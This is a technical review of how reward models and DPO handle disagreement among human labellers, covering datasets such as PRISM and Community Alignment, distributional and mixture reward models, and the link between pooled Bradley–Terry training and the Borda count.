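We can tell whether the same people take the same sides on different prompts only if a dataset records who made each judgement. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents PRISM, a dataset collected in late 2023 that does this for 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each participant described their background and values and then held about six conversations, some on any subject they liked, some on their values and some on a controversial topic. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message of each conversation. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the model they had rated highest. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, each linked by a pseudonymous identifier to the participant's profile.

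Participants broadly agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each quality between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They were much more divided over whether a model should reflect their own values, which received an average rating of 54 with a standard deviation of 26.

Participants' favourite models also varied by place and topic. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial topics but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from random samples of 100 people were also unstable. People who asked much the same question could still prefer different answers. In one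 group of prompts, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists.

In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of coming first against three randomly chosen rivals, compared with 25% if labellers had chosen at random. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. That may be right, but careless choices and near-ties would also lower the figure.

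Length, formatting and refusals together explained only 6% of the variation in PRISM scores, which seems to conflict with the importance of style in the taxonomy. The figure is low partly because Kirk and colleagues told the models to write no more than 50 words, so answers couldn't differ much in length. They also estimated a single effect of length for all labellers. If Ruth adds ten points for brevity and Omar subtracts ten, the average effect is zero even though length matters to both.

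PRISM participants were not always consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of those 136, the prompt, answer and model were exactly the same. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44, the person had no real preference to report. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14, they thought the person had formed a preference on the spot. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. One person can therefore read the same answer differently at different times, as two people can. The shares of 25 and 14 out of 44 describe only the inconsistent cases, and a person's slider scores can change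 without changing which of two answers they prefer.

Broad preferences may be steadier than individual choices. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 530 participants who returned about two years after writing a description of good AI behaviour in 2023. Of these, 92% still endorsed their description, but when they both rated and ranked four models in the same trial, they ranked their highest-rated model first only 68.8% of the time.

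PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so there is little overlap between them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a later dataset, Community Alignment, in which at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how a group divides over the same choice. The full dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median participant supplied 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, which makes it easier to check whether a person's tastes carry over from one prompt to another. Participants also explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons, which could help to distinguish differences in interpretation from differences in taste.

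How much labellers appear to disagree also depends on the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of users who write to a chatbot about struggling with a loss. Some might want comfort that draws on their faith, and others secular advice. If every available answer is secular, no comparison can reveal this difference. The researchers tested 21 language models and found that their answers in English leaned heavily towards secular values and self-expression. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four answers from one model included none that reflected traditional values, or none that emphasised economic and physical security. For the Community Alignment dataset, they therefore told a model to write several answers together and to represent diverse values among them. A low disagreement rate in an older dataset may mean only that the answers were too similar to divide people.

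Zhang, Milli and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries, using answers chosen to represent contrasting values. Each person's average choice gave a score from 0 (traditional) to 1 (secular), and a similar scale measured the other contrast. The scores varied widely within every country, but each person made only about seven choices on each scale, if the prompts were evenly divided. Someone who picked at random among the three answers would usually score between 0.2 and 0.8, so a wide spread alone does not show that people's values differ. Researchers could check whether they do by using half of each person's choices to predict the other half.

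### When averaging works

Developers often treat disagreement as noise. They assume that one answer to each prompt is better for everyone, that labellers make mistakes independently, and that each labeller is right more often than wrong. Under these assumptions, adding a few labellers makes the majority vote more accurate. If each labeller picks the better answer 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. Training a reward model can have a similar effect with only one labeller per pair, because the model's shared parameters combine evidence from many similar pairs.

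This describes slips well. It also works for near-ties, where averaging correctly gives a share close to 50% and a labeller loses little by getting the other answer. It is most plausible where labellers share a standard. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Agreement beyond chance was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology, but 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. On the Reddit summaries, each of the five labellers Dong and colleagues studied matched the majority between 81% and 87% of the time. None regularly dissented, so personalisation would probably add little.

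Even there, disagreement was concentrated on particular pairs, as it would be if some were near-ties, ambiguous or divisive. At least one of the five labellers dissented on 49% of pairs. If all five judged every pair and each slipped independently 12.6% of the time, the same share of pairs would be split, but only 12% would have two dissenters. Dong and colleagues' figures imply that 27% of pairs had two dissenters, so slips at a constant rate don't seem to explain the disagreement.

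Averaging also fails when errors lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found this pattern in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the labellers gave ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent labellers changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Carelessness alone could produce such a gap, because random ratings average 50 and so seem lenient on prompts that careful people rate near 100. Collecting more ratings from the same mix of people would not remove the bias.

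When labellers' preferences differ in lasting ways, no single answer is better for everyone. Suppose 55% of people prefer the longer answer, like Omar, and 45% prefer the short one, like Ruth. A thousand labellers will estimate the 55% accurately, but taking the majority's choice as the correct label still gives everyone the longer answer, including people like Ruth. Disagreement over what the prompt means has a similar effect, but a clarifying question to the user could resolve it.

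Some noise models give each labeller their own error rate, so that developers can rely less on careless people. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that no single measure of noise is enough, because slips, unstable judgements and real differences in values need different treatment. An error rate for Ruth would handle her slips well, but if most labellers prefer long answers, it would also count her preference for short ones as error. Reward models that output a distribution of scores instead of a single number can record this disagreement, though not necessarily its cause.

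Some disagreements come from inconsistent choices rather than different tastes, and the two are especially easy to confuse for a newcomer like Lena, who has made four comparisons. If she picks her usual favourite 80% of the time, the chance that all four choices match her usual preferences is 0.8⁴, or 41%. A model that adapts to her exact choices will therefore often learn at least one that she would usually reverse.

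## How a model can represent disagreement

Developers who expect labellers to disagree must choose how much of the disagreement their reward model will store. The model can store the majority's choice, the share of votes for each answer, a distribution of scores for each answer, a mixture of several reward functions, or a separate score for each labeller. These options are listed from least to most information, and the data they require generally become harder to collect in the same order.

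### Majority labels and vote shares

Suppose n people compare answers A and B, and k of them pick A. The majority label is 1 if k/n is greater than one half and 0 if it is smaller, so a 55–45 split in favor of A gets the same label as a unanimous vote for A. Developers need only one label per pair, and they train the reward model as if everyone had agreed with it.

Models trained this way can score two answers almost as far apart when labellers disagree about them as when they agree. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on one aggregated helpfulness score for each HelpSteer2 answer. On held-out pairs where no labeller rejected the majority's choice, the model's scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average. Where labellers significantly preferred opposite answers, the average difference was 1.34 points.

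A vote share keeps the size of the majority. If ω = k/n is the share of people who pick A, the loss becomes

loss = −ω log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − ω) log σ(r(B) − r(A)).

A 55% share then leads to a gap of 0.20 between the scores. The data must include several judgements of each pair, or enough similar pairs for the model to average over. Small panels give poor estimates of the share. If a population is evenly split, four labellers will still vote unanimously 12.5% of the time and 3–1 half the time.

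Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared vote shares with majority labels on MultiPref. They measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted chance and the actual pick. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.25. On the PPE-P benchmark, a model trained on vote shares scored 0.236 and one trained on majority labels scored 0.295, so the second was overconfident enough to do worse than a constant 50%. Majority labels did give higher accuracy on RewardBench, at 75.9% compared with 71.7%.

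As Fang and colleagues point out, a Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores. A gap of 0.20 might mean that everyone slightly prefers A, or that 55% of people strongly prefer A and 45% strongly prefer B, because both produce the same vote share.

### Two populations with the same votes

Two populations can disagree about the same pair in different ways. In one, everyone picks A at random half the time. In the other, half the people always pick A and half always pick B. If each person judges the pair once and the data leave out names, each new person has a 50% chance of picking A in either population, whatever the others picked. Every sequence of picks therefore has the same probability in both populations, so no number of anonymous comparisons would provide evidence about which population made them.

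Now suppose each person judges the pair twice, independently, and the data link their two picks.

| One person's two picks | Everyone tosses a coin | Two fixed camps |
|---|---|---|
| A both times | 25% | 50% |
| One of each | 50% | 0% |
| B both times | 25% | 50% |

One person switching picks when shown the same pair again rules out fixed camps. If ten people all repeat their first pick, coin-tossing is a poor explanation, since ten coin-tossers would all do so only once in 1,024 attempts. The data can be anonymous, as long as they show which two picks came from the same person.

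For less extreme populations, linked picks give the variance of pᵢ, each person's chance of picking A, as repeated judgements did earlier. The variance equals the share of people who pick A twice, minus the square of the overall share of picks for A. It is 0 for the coin-tossers and 0.25 for the fixed camps.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method of the usual kind, which minimises an average loss over the data, can reliably estimate from anonymous comparisons how much people's score gaps vary. Since few people judge the same pair twice, the paper's method trains an extra model on linked comparisons of different pairs and uses it to predict what would happen if someone did. It then divides the variance of pᵢ by the square of the logistic function's slope at the average gap, which converts differences in probability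 into approximate differences in score. The approximation is weak for extreme populations. For the two fixed camps it gives a standard deviation of 2 points, but people with gaps of 2 and −2 would pick their favourite only 88% of the time, whereas the camps always do.

### A distribution of scores for each answer

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a labeller's choice but is missing from the data, such as who the labeller is or how they interpreted the prompt. They prove that ordinary reward models average over hidden context according to the Borda count. Their alternative, distributional preference learning (DPL), gives each answer a range of possible scores.

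In the mean-and-variance form, the model outputs two numbers for each answer: a mean μ and a standard deviation s. To predict a comparison, it assumes that each answer's score comes from its own normal distribution, independently of the other, and that the higher score wins. This gives

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the long painkiller answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while the short one has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula predicts that 60% of labellers prefer the long answer. If the long answer's standard deviation were also 0.5, the prediction would be 76%.

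Training uses the same kind of loss as Bradley–Terry, with this probability in place of the logistic one. When the answer with the lower mean wins, a training step brings the means closer together and increases the standard deviations; when the other answer wins, the step does the opposite. Answers whose results are hard to predict therefore tend to get wide distributions.

The categorical form can represent distributions with two peaks. Developers fix a set of evenly spaced scores, and the model gives each answer a probability for every score. The chance that answer A beats answer B is the probability that A's score is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. For example, with possible scores of 0, 1 and 2, a long answer might have a 50% chance of 0 and a 50% chance of 2, because people either dislike or love it. If a short answer has an 80% chance of 1 and a 20% chance of 2, the long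 answer wins 40% of the time and ties 10% of the time, so its predicted chance of winning is 45%. A normal distribution fitted to the long answer's scores would peak at 1, even though nobody gives it that score.

Both forms can be trained on ordinary comparisons without names. To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of s²).

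A value near 1 means the text of the answers accounts for most of the variation in scores, while a low value means much of the variation comes from something outside the model's input.

A 2023 experiment tested whether r² falls when preferences conflict. In half of the dataset, labellers had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. The reward model was not given the instruction that applied to each comparison. In the mean-and-variance form, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined. In the categorical form, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Combining the data clearly lowered r² in both forms, but the mean-and-variance form gave 0.53 for the combined data and the categorical form gave the same value for the harmlessness data alone, so there is no fixed value of r² below which a developer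 should suspect a conflict.

The researchers also used the distributions to avoid answers that were helpful but harmful. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. DPL did worse when it compared average scores, at 30.5% and 32.1% for its two forms. Comparing scores at the first percentile of each distribution reduced these figures to 20.3% and 13.4%. Accuracy at judging helpfulness was then about 66% for both forms, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Using a low percentile helps because a harmful answer that some labellers would reward and others would reject gets a wide distribution, so its score at that percentile is low.

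DPL does not solve the problem of the two populations, because a wide distribution could describe either. The width also has no fixed unit. Fang and colleagues show that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. A standard deviation of 2 therefore has no meaning by itself, but r² is unaffected because the number cancels.

### Detecting divided opinion

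Zhang and colleagues changed the mean-and-variance form to allow the scores of two answers to be correlated during training, since people tend to judge similar answers alike. They also used the strength of each preference. A difference of less than 0.5 between the scores counts as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The model learns to match how often labellers gave each verdict. The cut-offs also set the scale of the scores, because doubling all the means and standard deviations would now change the predicted number of ties.

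Their other model predicts how many people will give each helpfulness score, from 1 to 5, to an answer. It treats an answer as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely. Training it requires direct ratings, so the researchers could use only HelpSteer2.

They tested how well each model could identify pairs on which people significantly preferred opposite answers. Their measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair on which people agreed, so guessing gives 0.5.

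| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Original mean-and-variance DPL | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Revised mean-and-variance model | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over ratings | – | 0.648 |

The ordinary models were slightly worse than guessing at telling divisive pairs from agreed ones, even when trained on every labeller's choice. The revised mean-and-variance model did better without losing pairwise accuracy. Its pairwise accuracy on MultiPref was 66.4%, compared with 53.3% for the original DPL method. But the best model's AUROC was 0.648, so it ranks an agreed pair as more divisive than a divided one about 35% of the time. Its ranking may be good enough for choosing pairs for people to check, but it is too weak to decide by itself which pairs are divisive.

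Fang and colleagues instead fix the unit of the scores with two coarse labels for each answer, which record whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Suppose the thresholds for these labels are 0 and 1. If an answer has an 84% chance of passing the lower threshold and a 50% chance of passing the higher one, its score must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chances are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

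Without these labels, the mean-and-variance model performed about as well as Bradley–Terry. After training on MultiPref, its accuracy on RewardBench was 73.2%, compared with 71.7% for Bradley–Terry. Adding the labels raised its accuracy to between 78.4% and 82.1%. However, the labels came from another reward model or from AI judges, so the gain may reflect extra information about quality and does not show that the standard deviations measure disagreement between people.

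In September 2026, Wang, He and colleagues compared predicted distributions directly with people's ratings in *Diffusion Reward Models*. Their model starts with random noise and turns it into scores in ten steps, guided by the prompt and the answer. Repeating this 32 times gives a distribution, which can have any number of peaks. They argue that people's judgements need this flexibility because 28% of HelpSteer2 answers received helpfulness ratings in separate clusters. But each answer had only a few ratings, and small samples often have gaps. If three people each had a 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% chance of choosing 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively, their ratings would leave an empty score between them about 40% of the time, even though this distribution has only one peak.

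The comparison with the ratings is better evidence. Wang and colleagues measured how far ratings would have to move, on average, to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.80 points, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the dataset's overall distribution for every answer. For correctness, their model beat the baseline on this measure but did worse on two others. The model predicted more than one peak for 37.6% of answers whose ratings differed by at most one point, and for 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. It therefore detects some disagreement but often predicts it where there is little. The researchers trained this version on ratings, so the results do not show that comparisons alone would be enough.

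### A mixture of reward functions

If each answer has its own separate distribution of scores, the model doesn't record which scores belong to the same person. Suppose developers add a slightly clumsier copy of each painkiller answer. Everyone prefers the originals to their copies, but people like Ruth prefer both short answers to both long ones, and people like Omar prefer the reverse. If the two groups are the same size, any long answer should beat any short one 50% of the time.

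No set of independent distributions can reproduce this. If the long original always beats its copy, some score must divide the two, with the original always above it and the copy always below. The same is true of the short pair. The original from the pair with the higher dividing score must then always beat the other pair's copy, or nearly always if the first preferences are only nearly unanimous.

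Two reward functions, one for each taste, represent these preferences easily. In a mixture, each function rⱼ has a weight αⱼ, the weights add up to 1, and

P(A preferred to B) = Σⱼ αⱼ σ(rⱼ(A) − rⱼ(B)).

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use a simpler version in which each function's whole weight goes to the answer it scores higher. They call a mixture pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score A higher equals the share of people who prefer A. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the two. Training requires vote shares, so several people must judge each pair, but the data need not record who they are.

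Suppose 70% of people prefer the long painkiller answer, and 90% prefer an accurate answer about tax to one with an error. A single function that predicts the majority's choice has squared errors of 0.09 and 0.01. Two functions with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 can match the painkiller vote exactly. They come closest on the tax question when both favour the accurate answer, which leaves the error at 0.01. Matching the votes on more pairs usually takes more functions.

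The number of functions doesn't have to grow with the population, just as a poll doesn't have to question everyone. If developers could draw k people at random and copy their preferences, the expected squared error on a pair would be p(1 − p)/k, where p is the true share. That error is at most 1/(4k), so 25 functions would be enough to keep it to 0.01, a typical miss of ten percentage points. In practice, developers cannot observe anyone's full preferences, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated mixture is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

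They therefore build the mixture one function at a time. The first reward model learns the vote shares, the next learns the remaining errors, and they refit the weights after each addition. On four datasets, mixtures of two to four models had a lower calibration error on held-out prompts than any single function that always sides with one answer could achieve. Improvement slowed after about six models. One of the datasets, PersonalLLM, used scores from other models instead of human votes. The functions were most alike on the Reddit summaries, where labellers mostly agree.

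A single Bradley–Terry model can easily beat this baseline by predicting 70%, which matches the painkiller vote. The advantage of a mixture is that each function represents a definite view, so developers can train a separate policy on each. They could then show users answers from several policies, let each user choose a policy, or select one at random according to the weights.

Even a perfectly calibrated mixture may not contain the views people hold. Suppose half the population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. People split evenly on every pair, and nobody puts B first. If half instead rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, people still split evenly on every pair, but half put B first. A mixture fitted to the votes on pairs could describe either population. Halpern and colleagues suggest asking people to rank larger sets of answers, or to pick the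 best of several.

### A score for each labeller

A mixture describes the population without assigning a view to anyone in it. To predict Ruth's choices in particular, the model needs a score that depends on who is judging. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each labeller i a utility uᵢ, with random errors of scale τ, so that

P(labeller i prefers A to B) = σ((uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B)) / τ).

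The coin-tossers then all have a gap of zero, while the two fixed camps have large gaps in opposite directions.

The data must show which comparisons came from the same labeller and include enough of them to estimate that person's scores. A separate reward model for each labeller would need far more comparisons than most people supply, so developers usually share most of the model between labellers and represent each person with a short list of numbers, called an embedding. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes one such system, Jury Learning, which combines embeddings of the text, the labeller and the labeller's demographic group to predict individual votes. Developers can then choose a jury and see its predicted votes.

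A fixed score for each labeller still cannot represent a person's preferences if they are circular or depend on something else missing from the data. Ruth may want one line about painkillers when she has a headache and three paragraphs when she is looking after her father. If the prompt is the same both times, her choices look inconsistent. The model also has no embedding for Lena, so developers must either estimate one from her support set or give her the answer that suits the population as a whole.

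## What pooling everyone's comparisons does

Pooled training gives each answer one score even when labellers want different things, so it has to settle their disagreements by some rule, usually one that nobody chose. That rule is close to a voting method called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the chance that a random labeller prefers it to a random other answer. In an election where voters rank the candidates, this is equivalent to giving a candidate one point for every rival that each voter ranks below them.

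### The theorem and its proof

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled Bradley–Terry training ranks answers in the order of their Borda counts. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, spread equally across all pairs of answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score, independently of the others. It makes no assumption about how labellers disagree.

To prove it, fix a prompt and write p(A, C) for the share of labellers who prefer A to C. At the best fit, the gradient of the loss with respect to each score is zero. For each answer A, this means that

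sum over C ≠ A of σ(r(A) − r(C)) = sum over C ≠ A of p(A, C).

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for A if A is compared once with every other answer. The right side is A's actual number of wins, W(A), which is its Borda count multiplied by the number of other answers.

Now add ½ to both sides, as if A had also met itself and tied. Since σ(0) = ½, the left side becomes f(r(A)), where

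f(t) = sum over all C of σ(t − r(C)).

The sum now covers every answer, so f is the same function for A as for any other answer B. The function f increases with t because each of its terms does. If W(A) is greater than W(B), then f(r(A)) is greater than f(r(B)), so r(A) is greater than r(B). The same steps in reverse prove the converse.

If one answer wins every comparison, no finite scores minimise the loss, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores. The penalty adds a multiple of t to f, but f still increases, so the argument holds.

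Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation that matches predicted wins to actual wins back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. Those early versions assumed that the choices followed the Bradley–Terry model. The survey also proves a version of the theorem for developers who draw both answers independently from one source, such as the current policy. In that version, the Borda count weights each opponent by how often the source produces it.

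Both versions need every answer to face the same mix of opponents. Otherwise f differs between answers, and one answer may have a higher win rate only because its opponents were weaker.

### Five people and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. The table compares their votes with the predictions of a Bradley–Terry model fitted with equal weight on each pair of colours.

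| Comparison | Votes | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 2 of 5 | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 5 of 5 | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 3 of 5 | 60% | 78% |

Red has the highest Borda count, with seven wins to blue's six and green's two. But blue is the first choice of a majority, and it beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. This makes blue the Condorcet winner, an option that wins a majority against each other option.

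With green's score set to 0, the best fit gives red about 1.55 and blue about 1.24. The gap of 0.31 between them gives red a 58% chance of beating blue, so the model picks the wrong winner for that pair. Every prediction misses by the same 18 points, because there are only three pairs and each colour's errors have to cancel.

The policy can turn this small gap into a large one. Suppose the starting model names each colour a third of the time. When the penalty strength β is 1, the best policy names red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. When β is 0.1, it names red about 95% of the time and almost never names green.

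If developers replace the votes on each pair with a majority label before training, the winner changes to blue, which wins two contests, while red wins one and green none. Halpern, Micha and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority votes they win.

### How the choice of pairs changes the winner

Suppose the developers drop the comparison between red and green, perhaps to save money on labels because everyone agrees about it. The scores can match the two remaining comparisons exactly. Blue beats each of the other two colours 60% of the time, so its score is log 1.5, or 0.41, higher than theirs. Blue now comes first, and red and green tie, although all five people prefer red to green.

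The fit looks better than before because every prediction matches the data, and a held-out test on the same kinds of pairs would reveal no problem. Asking about red and green less often has a milder version of the same effect. Red and blue tie when the developers ask about red and green a third as often as about each of the other pairs, and blue wins below that rate.

This refit breaks the theorem's condition, because red and blue no longer meet the same opponents. But the winner can also change when the condition holds. If developers draw both answers independently from one source, and green makes up a share g of the draws, then

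Borda count of red − Borda count of blue = 0.5g − 0.1.

Red therefore comes first only if green makes up more than a fifth of the draws. Everyone prefers red to green, but only a narrow majority prefers blue to green, so each appearance of green helps red more than blue. The order of red and blue depends on how often the source produces green, even though nobody puts green first.

This is hard to control with language models because they write the same answer in many wordings. Suppose a policy produces three wordings of red, three of blue and one of green, and the developers sample all seven equally. Green's share falls to a seventh, and blue wins. Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out that the number of variants of an answer often depends as much on how developers sampled and filtered the text as on what people prefer.

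Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They used the responses to estimate how strongly different groups favoured each option, then calculated Borda rankings for different mixes of options. Changing the mix could alter the ranking on 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option on 136. For half of the questions where the ranking could change, shifting less than 23% of the sampling from some options to others was enough to change it. The study used survey options and estimated utilities, so the 20% does not predict how often rankings of chatbot answers would change, but it does show that the effect is not limited to the colours example.

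### When the score matches average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ranking answers by pooled score gives the same order as ranking them by average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer, apart from some unusual distributions. This result covers ordinary differences in taste that spread opinion about every answer equally, but not an answer that most people find slightly annoying and a few people badly need.

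Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, and 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2 points. But if all users pick the answer they prefer, 80% of comparisons favour the answer that leaves the grant out. The pooled model then scores the answer that mentions the grant lower by log 4, or 1.39, so training makes the chatbot mention it less.

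The minority's strong need disappears because the Borda count reflects only how each person ranks the answers, not how strongly they feel about them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an answer's Borda count equals its percentile in each person's ranking of all the answers, averaged over people. An answer that would make one person lose their place at college therefore counts the same as one that would mildly irritate another, if each person ranks that answer last.

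The score can favour the wrong answer even when the majority prefers the right one. In another of their examples, answer A is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest. Answer B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and answer C is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and in every pair a majority prefers the answer with the higher average. Yet B wins the Borda count, with an average win rate of 65% compared with 60% for A, because 90% of people prefer B to C.

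Random error in people's choices gives some information about how strongly they prefer one option to another. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that, under the Bradley–Terry model, many comparisons from people with the same utilities would be enough to recover those utilities. But in pooled data each comparison may come from a different person, so developers cannot sort people into groups and estimate each group's utilities.

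An example from Shirali and colleagues shows that pooled choices can barely change when the better answer on average does. For 90% of people, answer B is half a point better than answer A, while the other 10% find B offensive and put it 10.5 points below A. On average, A is better by 0.6 points, but 56.0% of pooled choices favour B. If the offended group instead put B only 2.5 points below A, B would be better on average by 0.2 points, but its share of the choices would rise only to 56.8%.

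In other cases the vote does not change at all. Suppose half of one population gains 3 points from an answer and half loses 1, while half of another gains 1 and half loses 3. If people always pick what they prefer, both populations split evenly, although the average effect is positive in the first and negative in the second. Any method that uses only anonymous comparisons must treat the two populations alike, so it will be wrong about at least one. Shirali and colleagues extend this impossibility result to people who choose with random error, including those who follow the Bradley–Terry model.

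Average utility is not necessarily a better target, because a small group can outweigh everyone else if its feelings are strong enough. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

### What DPO learns from mixed labellers

DPO skips the reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry loss, so it produces the same ranking. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, DPO gives the answers with the highest Borda counts the largest increase in probability relative to the starting model. These Borda counts weight each opponent by how often it was sampled.

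They illustrate the result with summaries of three lengths. One type of user gives a long summary 4 points, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. Another type gives the same scores in reverse, and a third gives medium 1 and the others 0. If the types are equally common, long and short summaries each average 1.33 points and medium ones average 1, but DPO ranks medium ones highest. People choose medium over either alternative only 50.3% of the time, but would do so 67% of the time if they always picked the summary they scored higher. Random error in people's choices therefore affects how well a compromise does. In another of the paper's examples, doubling that error reverses DPO's ranking of two answers.

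Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy should maximise the average reward across types. Comparisons leave an arbitrary constant in each type's rewards, and only a weighted sum combines those rewards into a ranking that doesn't depend on the constants. Equal weight for everyone then seems natural.

Developers can get closer to this average if they know which comparisons came from the same person. As described earlier, this lets them estimate V, the variance of people's score gaps. The corrected version of DPO replaces its usual prediction σ(h), where h is the gap implied by the policy, with

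σ(h) + ½ σ″(h) V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Take the earlier case in which half of the labellers have a gap of 3 and half a gap of −1, which produces a 61% vote. Ordinary DPO expects 73% from the average gap of 1. The corrected formula, with a variance of 4, gives 55%, which halves the error but overshoots.

In a simulation with 40 possible answers and three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise, while corrected DPO favoured the answers with the highest average reward. Corrected DPO came closer to the best policy with a correction stronger than the theoretical recommendation.

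The developers can recover the average gap exactly if the types are equally common and one labeller of each type judges every pair. They then train only on the pairs where all the types agree. Because σ(z)/σ(−z) = e^z, the chance that everyone picks A divided by the chance that everyone picks B is e raised to the sum of the types' gaps. Dividing that exponent by the number of types gives the average gap. In the example with gaps of 3 and −1, both types pick A 25.6% of the time and both pick B 3.5% of the time. The ratio is 7.4, or e², so the average gap is 2/2 = 1.

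The developers must discard the other 71% of pairs, on which the types disagree. With ten types, each equally likely to prefer either option, all ten would agree on only one pair in 512. Shirali and colleagues prove that if there are more than three types and they follow the Bradley–Terry model, any DPO-style loss guaranteed to find the best policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree.

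The researchers tested the unanimous-pairs method on Llama-3-8B, an open language model, with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The reward model's ranking of held-out pairs agreed with the average reward 93.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% for ordinary pooled training. For DPO the figures were 71.7% and 67.4%. However, the researchers redrew the three simulated choices for each pair until they agreed, so no pair had to be discarded. The test therefore shows the method's benefit but leaves out most of the data loss it would normally cause.

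They suggest that it may be more practical to train a separate reward model for each type of labeller, average the models' scores, use the averages to relabel the comparisons, and run DPO on the relabelled data. This method uses the disagreements between labellers, but developers must know each labeller's type and train and store a reward model for each type.

The average also depends on the unit of each type's scores, which the comparisons do not determine. In the earlier example, the fit turned Ruth's gap of 4 into 1 and Omar's gap of 1 into 2. Averaging the fitted scores favours the long answer by 0.5, while averaging the gaps they actually feel favours the short one by 1.5. Even a method that recovers the average reward exactly can therefore give more weight to people who choose consistently than to people who care more.

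### Consensus against majority

Maura-Rivero and colleagues find red's victory hard to defend. They argue that a language model should return whatever a majority prefers, and three out of five people put blue first. They also object that adding green changes the order of red and blue. Blue wins 60–40 without green, and adding green doesn't change anyone's opinion of red or blue. They propose replacing the Borda rule with one that always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one.

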